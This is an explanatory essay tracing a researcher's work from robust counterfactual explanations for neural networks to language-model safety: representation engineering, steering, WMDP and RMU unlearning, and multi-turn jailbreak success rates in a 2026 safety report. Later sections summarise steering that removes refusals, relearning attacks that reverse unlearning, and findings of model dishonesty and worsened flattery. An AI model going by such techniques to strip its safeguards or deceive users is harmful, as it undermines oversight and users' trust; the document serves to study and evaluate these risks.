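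The bound is loose. If the weights don't change, the left side is zero, but the right side still contains half the length of $w$. Greater confidence can at most halve the bound, because the term with $s$ can't exceed the other two terms in the bracket combined. A smaller $K$ shrinks the whole bound. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not directly limit how often counterfactuals fail.

Stable Neighbor Search starts from a counterfactual $x$ that another method has found. The original plan was to search within a distance $\delta$ of it for a point $x'$ that maximises the network's probability minus $K$, now taken for the whole network, without changing the predicted class. Several simplifications made this practical:

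1. The authors replaced $K$ with the steepest gradient on the line from zero to $x'$.
2. Optimising that gradient requires expensive second derivatives, so they counted only the slope in the direction of the line.
3. They replaced the penalty on this slope with a reward for the area under the curve of probabilities along the line.
4. They dropped the separate reward for a high probability at $x'$, since a larger area already encourages it.

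The final objective is

$$x_c=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta}\int_0^1\sigma(tx')\,dt$$

where $\sigma(tx')$ is the probability of the desired class at a fraction $t$ of the way from zero to $x'$. The algorithm approximates the integral with ten points and improves $x'$ over 200 steps.

The final objective rewards high probabilities along most of the line, and slow change only indirectly, as three invented candidates show. Candidate A has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 along the line, which average 0.3. B has 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.7, and C has 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9, which average 0.5. The search ranks B, which is at the end of a long level stretch, above A, which comes straight after a jump. It also ranks B above C, although B's largest jump is 0.8 and C's is only 0.3. A penalty on the steepest slope would have favoured C.

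The algorithm also has the baseline problem of integrated gradients. Zero is each feature's average in German Credit, where the data are standardised, but its lowest value in HELOC, where features are scaled from 0 to 1. The algorithm therefore examines quite different lines in the two datasets.

### Gains in consistency and costs in distance

Starting from the smallest-$\ell_2$ counterfactuals, Stable Neighbor Search had these effects (the failure rates are for new random starts):

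| Dataset | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Distance before | Distance after | Pawelczyk's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 6% | 4.49 | 6.23 | 7.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 72% | 4% | 2.65 | 4.68 | 4.24 |
| HELOC | 61% | 0% | 0.11 | 1.71 | 1.35 |
| Seizure | 77% | 13% | 8.23 | 9.60 | 13.66 |
| CTG | 49% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Warfarin | 30% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 2.62 |

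When models were retrained with one record removed, the failure rate was at most 4%, whatever the starting method. A competitor did better only on Seizure with new random starts, where Pawelczyk's method failed 11% of the time.

The paper reports that its counterfactuals were closer to the original input than Pawelczyk's on five of the six datasets. This is true when the search starts from PGD's counterfactuals, but when it starts from the $\ell_2$ ones, the results are closer on only four. Starting from PGD's counterfactuals also led to more failures on some datasets. On Taiwanese Credit, for example, the failure rate was 11% instead of 4%.

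On HELOC the distance grew about fifteenfold. The objective has no penalty for distance, and the experiment allowed the search to move up to 1.68 from its starting point. The averages imply that it moved at least 1.60. The chosen limit therefore largely determined the increase in distance, and a smaller limit might have given the same consistency.

They also did not test a search that moved equally far while only raising the network's confidence. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) ran a related comparison on German Credit in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*. Their method, T-Rex, samples points around a counterfactual and favours places where the output is high on average and varies little. At an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.76, 71% of the counterfactuals chosen by confidence alone stayed valid after retraining from new random starts,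 compared with 67% of those chosen by the full T-Rex measure. The full measure reached 89%, but at a distance of 0.91. In this test, checking the surrounding points had no clear advantage over using confidence alone at the same distance.

Hamman and colleagues also tested Stable Neighbor Search and confirmed that it works. On HELOC, it raised the share of $\ell_1$ counterfactuals that stayed valid after retraining from a new random start from 38.8% to 98.0%. T-Rex reached 98.2%, and its counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs, at a distance of 1.02 instead of 1.20. On CTG, both methods reached 100%, but the gap in distance was larger, with 1.11 for T-Rex and 3.34 for Stable Neighbor Search.

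*RecourseBench* (2026) reports another reimplementation. Only 17 of 36 measurements came within 15% of the original values, but failure rates changed in the direction that Black and colleagues had reported. Some of the mismatches are an artefact of the scoring, because any non-zero result counts as a mismatch when the original value is zero.

### Guarantees and other kinds of retraining

In their survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) list Stable Neighbor Search among the methods without a guarantee. Hamman and colleagues tried to provide one for neural networks. They define the stability of a counterfactual $x$ from $k$ random points $x_i$ around it:

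$$R(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(m(x_i)-\gamma\|x-x_i\|\big)$$

Here $m$ is the original network's probability for the desired class, and $\gamma$ limits how fast any retrained network's probability can change. They prove that the retrained network's probability $M(x)$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(M(x)\ge R(x)-\epsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\left(\frac{-k\epsilon^2}{8(\gamma_m+\gamma)^2\tau^2}\right)$$

where $\gamma_m$ is the corresponding limit for the original network and $\tau$ is the spread of the random points. If $R(x)-\epsilon$ is at least 0.5, the counterfactual survives with at least the probability on the right.

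That probability approaches 1 as $k$ grows, and anyone can increase $k$ by sampling more points, without retraining any networks. This works because the theorem assumes that every retrained network's average output around the counterfactual stays within $\epsilon/2$ of the original's. So the guarantee depends mostly on an assumption about retraining that a bank would have to check separately. The experiments also use a version of T-Rex that replaces the unknown $\gamma$ with an estimate, and Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that this version lacks the guarantee.

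Other researchers have limited how far each weight may change. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that computing a counterfactual's robustness exactly under such limits is NP-complete, which makes an exact method impractical for large networks. They instead estimate robustness by sampling changed weights.

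Kostrzewa and Zięba tested how well such guarantees hold under ordinary retraining. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of the counterfactuals from Marzari and colleagues' sampling method stayed valid under small random changes to the weights, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random initialization. The guarantee doesn't cover new initializations, so this result doesn't contradict it. Small weight changes altered about 1% of the networks' predictions, while new initializations altered 4.6%.

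RobX was the most consistent method in their comparison. It scores a point by the average output around it minus the standard deviation, and moves low-scoring points towards a stable training record. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived every kind of change tested, including new architectures. This supports the principle behind Stable Neighbor Search, although some of RobX's success may come from staying close to real records.

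Stable Neighbor Search was not one of the six robust methods in that comparison. Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025) also left it out of *RobustX*, a software library with nine robust methods. Black and colleagues and Hamman and colleagues tested it only with new random starts and the removal of at most 1% of the training data, so how well it would survive a change of architecture is unknown.

A more direct approach is to train several plausible models in advance and look for counterfactuals that they assign to the desired class. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the user sets the minimum average probability that the group must assign to that class. Stable Neighbor Search takes less work to set up because it needs only the original network, but it has to use that network alone to infer how others might differ.

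### Fairness and feasibility

A counterfactual can remain valid after every retraining and still be useless to the person who receives it. For example, a bank might tell a 25-year-old that she would get the loan if she were 40, and all 100 retrained networks may approve the loan at that age. The objective of Stable Neighbor Search does not prevent changes to age or other fixed features. Black and colleagues mention methods with such constraints but did not test them, and they state that they do not consider causality. Their search may therefore recommend raising one feature without accounting for its effect on the others.

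Some of the counterfactuals from Stable Neighbor Search also look unrealistic. Hamman and colleagues used a standard outlier test that gives +1 to a point resembling the data and −1 to an anomaly. On the CTG dataset, Stable Neighbor Search's counterfactuals averaged −1.00, so the test classed all of them as anomalies. T-Rex's averaged 0.83.

Hamman and colleagues warn that robust counterfactuals can still be unfair. A bank might tell one group of applicants to earn 3,000 more and another group, with the same ability to repay, to earn 12,000 more. Both answers could remain valid after retraining, because networks trained on nearly the same data are likely to learn the same bias. Black and colleagues caution that more stable explanations could encourage companies to use a deep network where a simpler model would suit the task better.

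### Good explanations and good models

Black and colleagues write that their work adds to the view that "good explanations require good models to begin with". Wang's comparisons of ordinary and robust image classifiers support this view for attributions, but the retraining experiment is weaker evidence for it, because the researchers searched for better counterfactuals within each unchanged network instead of comparing better networks with worse ones. They usually succeeded, even though the networks had no special training. On four of the six datasets, when the search started from the $\ell_2$ counterfactuals, at most 4% of the resulting counterfactuals failed after the network was retrained from a new random start.

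Their second theorem gives a reason to expect better models to help, since a network with a smaller $K$ everywhere should have more stable counterfactuals. They could have tested this by training robust versions of the same networks and comparing how often ordinary counterfactuals fail. They could also have compared the counterfactuals' distances from the original inputs, which may grow if robust training moves the decision boundary away from those inputs.

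Other researchers have since changed how networks are trained. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses a training objective meant to make a network's counterfactuals more plausible and easier to act on. In an earlier experiment described by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, Ferrario and Loi added counterfactuals to the training data and found that the counterfactuals were more likely to stay valid when the data later shifted. That result supports the claim about good models more directly than Stable Neighbor Search does, because Ferrario and Loi improved the explanations by changing the model.

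## What the published record shows about the move to language-model safety

Wang was already working on language-model safety when he submitted his thesis in August 2023. According to *Research Publications*, the list on his website, he was second author of a July 2023 paper on attacks against aligned language models, with Fredrikson among his co-authors. He does not appear to have explained publicly why he changed subject. In the thesis acknowledgements, he describes only an earlier turning point, when Datta's lecture on explaining neural networks confirmed his decision to do a doctorate. Any link between his early and later work has to be inferred from the papers, their dates and their authors.

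### Alignment in the thesis

Wang opens the thesis with a question the mathematician Norbert Wiener asked in 1960, whether the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really want. He defines an aligned system as one that advances the objective its makers intended. For an image classifier, he reduces this to a basic requirement called output alignment, which means that the classifier gives the same answers as a person with the necessary knowledge and tools. Nobody can check this on every possible image, so he turns to a condition that an aligned classifier must meet. He calls it feature alignment, which means that the classifier uses the features people would use.

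That condition may not be strictly necessary. If two features always occur together, a network can use one while people use the other, and their answers will never differ. Wang's argument depends on pictures in which one feature appears without the other, such as a cat without its usual blanket. Those pictures are common enough to make feature alignment a useful warning sign.

Wang also says that output alignment in his sense doesn't require the outputs to be ethical. He distinguishes it from the alignment of language models with human values, for which he mentions training on human feedback. The thesis connects his image research to AI safety through a shared concept. But he wrote it after he had begun to publish on safety, and none of the titles on his list from 2020 to 2022 mentions alignment, so the thesis is weak evidence of why he did his early work, though it is good evidence of how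 he saw that work in 2023.

### From input scores to paths inside a network

Three years earlier, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) had studied the inside of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*. They traced the route by which each input word affected the answer, rather than only scoring each word.

BERT keeps a representation of each word at every layer. Attention heads carry information between words, and a skip connection copies a word's own representation to the next layer. A pattern $\pi$ is a sequence of such points, or nodes, from an input word to the output. Its influence is

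$$\mathcal{I}(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\prod_{i}\frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)}$$

Each factor is the rate at which one node changes with the node before it. The average runs over points $z$ on a straight line from a blank word to the actual word, as in integrated gradients. The output is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's, for example "is" minus "are".

Suppose an input $x$ feeds two nodes, $2x$ and $-x$, and the output is three times the first plus four times the second. The input's influence on the output is 6 through the first node and −4 through the second. An attribution to the input gives only the total, 2, and does not show the two large effects that mostly cancel.

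A typical sentence had at least $10^{11}$ paths through BERT, too many to check, so Lu and colleagues used a greedy search. The search starts with the word and the output, then adds the node that keeps the most influence at each layer. It may miss the best path, and it keeps only one node per layer even if the information spreads over several.

Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the detailed patterns, so attention weights, which other researchers had used to map information flow, leave out much of that flow. The patterns also suggested that BERT sometimes chooses the right verb for the wrong reason. In sentences like "the farmer that the boys love is happy", it seemed to treat "that" as a singular pronoun, which happens to favour "is". A classifier that recognises cats by their blankets has the same kind of problem. The authors acknowledge that they based such readings on a few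 examples.

To test the patterns, they kept only the nodes on them and set the others to zero. Accuracy on sentences of this type stayed at 96%, the same as for the full model. When the nodes were chosen by attention weights instead, accuracy was 61%, and with conductance, an existing gradient method, it was 93%.

But on a task about the gender of pronouns such as "himself", the reduced version of BERT scored 99% and the full model 73%. A faithful summary of BERT should reproduce its mistakes too. The search targeted the correct answers, and the test kept only patterns from words that favoured those answers, so this selection probably accounts for some of the accuracy.

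### Directions for general concepts

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues looked for representations of general concepts such as honesty, truth and risk, whereas influence patterns explain one sentence at a time. Wang was fourteenth of the paper's 21 authors, and Fredrikson was another.

To find a direction for honesty, the researchers give a language model the same statement twice, once instructing it to be honest and once instructing it to be dishonest. They record the model's representation at each token (a word or part of a word) and subtract one recording from the other. They repeat this for many statements and compute the direction, called the reading vector, along which the differences vary most.

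The subtraction removes whatever the two recordings share. Suppose one statement gives (5, 1) under the honest instruction and (3, 1) under the dishonest one, and another gives (2, 4) and (0, 4). The statements have quite different representations, but subtracting the dishonest recording from the honest one gives (2, 0) for both, so honesty lies along the first coordinate.

With a reading vector $v$ and a representation $R$, the two basic operations are

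$$\text{read: } R\cdot v \qquad\qquad \text{shift: } R' = R+\alpha v$$

The first gives an honesty score. The second pushes the model towards honesty if $\alpha$ is positive and away from it if $\alpha$ is negative. The honesty vector distinguished the two instructions on new examples more than 90% of the time. It was less specific as a lie detector, because it also responded when the model only considered the consequences of lying.

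The main experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A 13-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA-2 chose the right answer 35.9% of the time. Adding a fixed reading vector raised this to 42.4%. Computing a new difference for each question between prompts that asked for a truthful and an untruthful answer raised it to 54.0%, but took over three times as much computation.

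Zou and colleagues report that, for a 70-billion-parameter version of the model, choosing answers by a truth direction gave up to 69.8% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for the standard method. The standard method picks the answer the model rates most probable as text, and misconceptions are common in text. The gap shows that the model's representations hold information that this method misses. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model often knows the truth and is dishonest about it, but calling this dishonesty requires the further assumption that a probable answer is one the model asserts.

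They also tested whether their directions affect behaviour. In an experiment on how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is, logistic regression, a standard technique, found the direction that best predicted the labels, but strengthening or suppressing that direction barely changed what the model wrote. A direction can therefore accurately indicate a concept even if the model does not use it, just as a heatmap can look plausible without being faithful to the model.

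The paper offers little support for the methods Wang studied in his doctorate. It calls input attributions in general "saliency maps", including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. It notes doubts about their reliability and says they give "limited insight into the internal representations of networks". The passage cites none of Wang's own papers, and because the paper has 21 authors, there is no way to know whether he wrote the passage. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, draws a similar contrast between attribution and the search for high-level concepts across many neurons.

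Steering a model by its representations now works in some cases, but it has large side effects. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods, two of them from *Representation Engineering*, on three models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. The methods were best at stopping models from refusing harmful requests and had more modest effects on hallucination (false or unsupported statements).

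All five methods also changed behaviours the researchers had not targeted. Social behaviours, which include flattery and keeping users talking, got worse by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left. Testing only the target behaviour would not have revealed these changes. The models are small by 2026 standards, so the sizes of the effects may differ in larger ones.

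### Unlearning

Wang was also one of more than fifty authors of a paper that used representations to remove knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote several thousand multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains a model with a two-part objective:

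$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{forget}}\|h(t)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{retain}}\|h(t)-h_0(t)\|^2$$

Here $h(t)$ is the retrained model's representation of token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the original model's. The first part uses hazardous text and pulls all representations towards the same point $c\,u$, so that later layers can't use them. The vector $u$ is a random direction, and $c$ sets the distance. The second part uses ordinary text from Wikipedia and penalises any change from the original representations. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two parts.

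Li and colleagues applied RMU to biosecurity and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after, where guessing would give 25%:

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
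| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The small losses in the last column are averages over many subjects, but scores fell sharply on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material. The Wikipedia text contained little to indicate which related knowledge the method should keep. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) also reports that a single term from the forgotten material can make a model unlearned this way misbehave, even on a harmless question.

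Because RMU changes only three layers, Li and colleagues suspected that it might hide knowledge more than erase it. Later tests showed that the removal was incomplete, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes RMU's changes as easily reversible. RMU remains one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026).

The paper cites representation engineering as the inspiration for RMU. RMU needs much less understanding of the model, because the direction it uses is random and doesn't correspond to any concept, whereas an honesty vector is useful only if it corresponds to honesty.

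### Continuity and change

The clearest continuity is in Wang's collaborators. Fredrikson, one of his two supervisors, also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*. Its first author, Andy Zou, had also worked with Wang and Fredrikson on a 2023 paper about image classifiers with guaranteed robustness. All three also co-wrote a March 2026 paper about attacks on AI agents, included in Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*. Datta, the other supervisor, was not an author of *Representation Engineering* or the WMDP paper.

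The techniques are less closely related. The BERT paper uses gradients to measure influence, but the reading vectors are computed from recorded activity without gradients. RMU uses gradients only to adjust weights, as almost all neural network training does.

Testing by intervention did carry over to the safety work. Wang's 2020 tests removed pixels to measure necessity and restored them to measure sufficiency, and Zou and colleagues propose removing and restoring a representation for the same two purposes. But they compare these tests to lesion studies in neuroscience and rescue experiments in genetics, so the resemblance does not show that the idea came from Wang. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that methods for inputs and for internal components commonly share perturbations, gradients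 and linear approximations, so the use of these techniques is poor evidence of one researcher's influence.

The kind of explanation changed more. A boundary-based attribution explains why a network gave a particular label to a particular photograph, while a reading vector is supposed to represent honesty in any conversation, so researchers have to show that it works on examples very different from those used to find it. The later papers also use representations to change models. Two chapters of Wang's thesis are about training robust models, but there he altered the training and then checked whether the attributions improved. In representation engineering, researchers use the direction they find to change the model.

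Robustness has remained a subject of Wang's work for longer than explanation has. His publication list has no entry under interpretability after his thesis, and it includes *Representation Engineering* under safety. His later papers are mostly about safeguards, evaluation, and attacks on language models and agents. The Org's directory entry *Zifan Wang* places him at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, then at the start-up Tiny Fish and the data company Scale AI, and at Meta since September 2025.

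Wang lists himself as "adversarial robustness lead" for Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026, which credits teams as its authors. Robustness here means the language model's resistance to attempts to make it break its rules. Automated attackers that adapted over several conversational turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark did best on requests for help with cyberattacks, where attackers succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% to 59.0% for the other models. In the thesis, the attacker could move an image only a small distance $\epsilon$, which made it possible to prove some networks safe within that limit. Such a proof would not cover the attackers in the Meta report, because they could rewrite the whole request.
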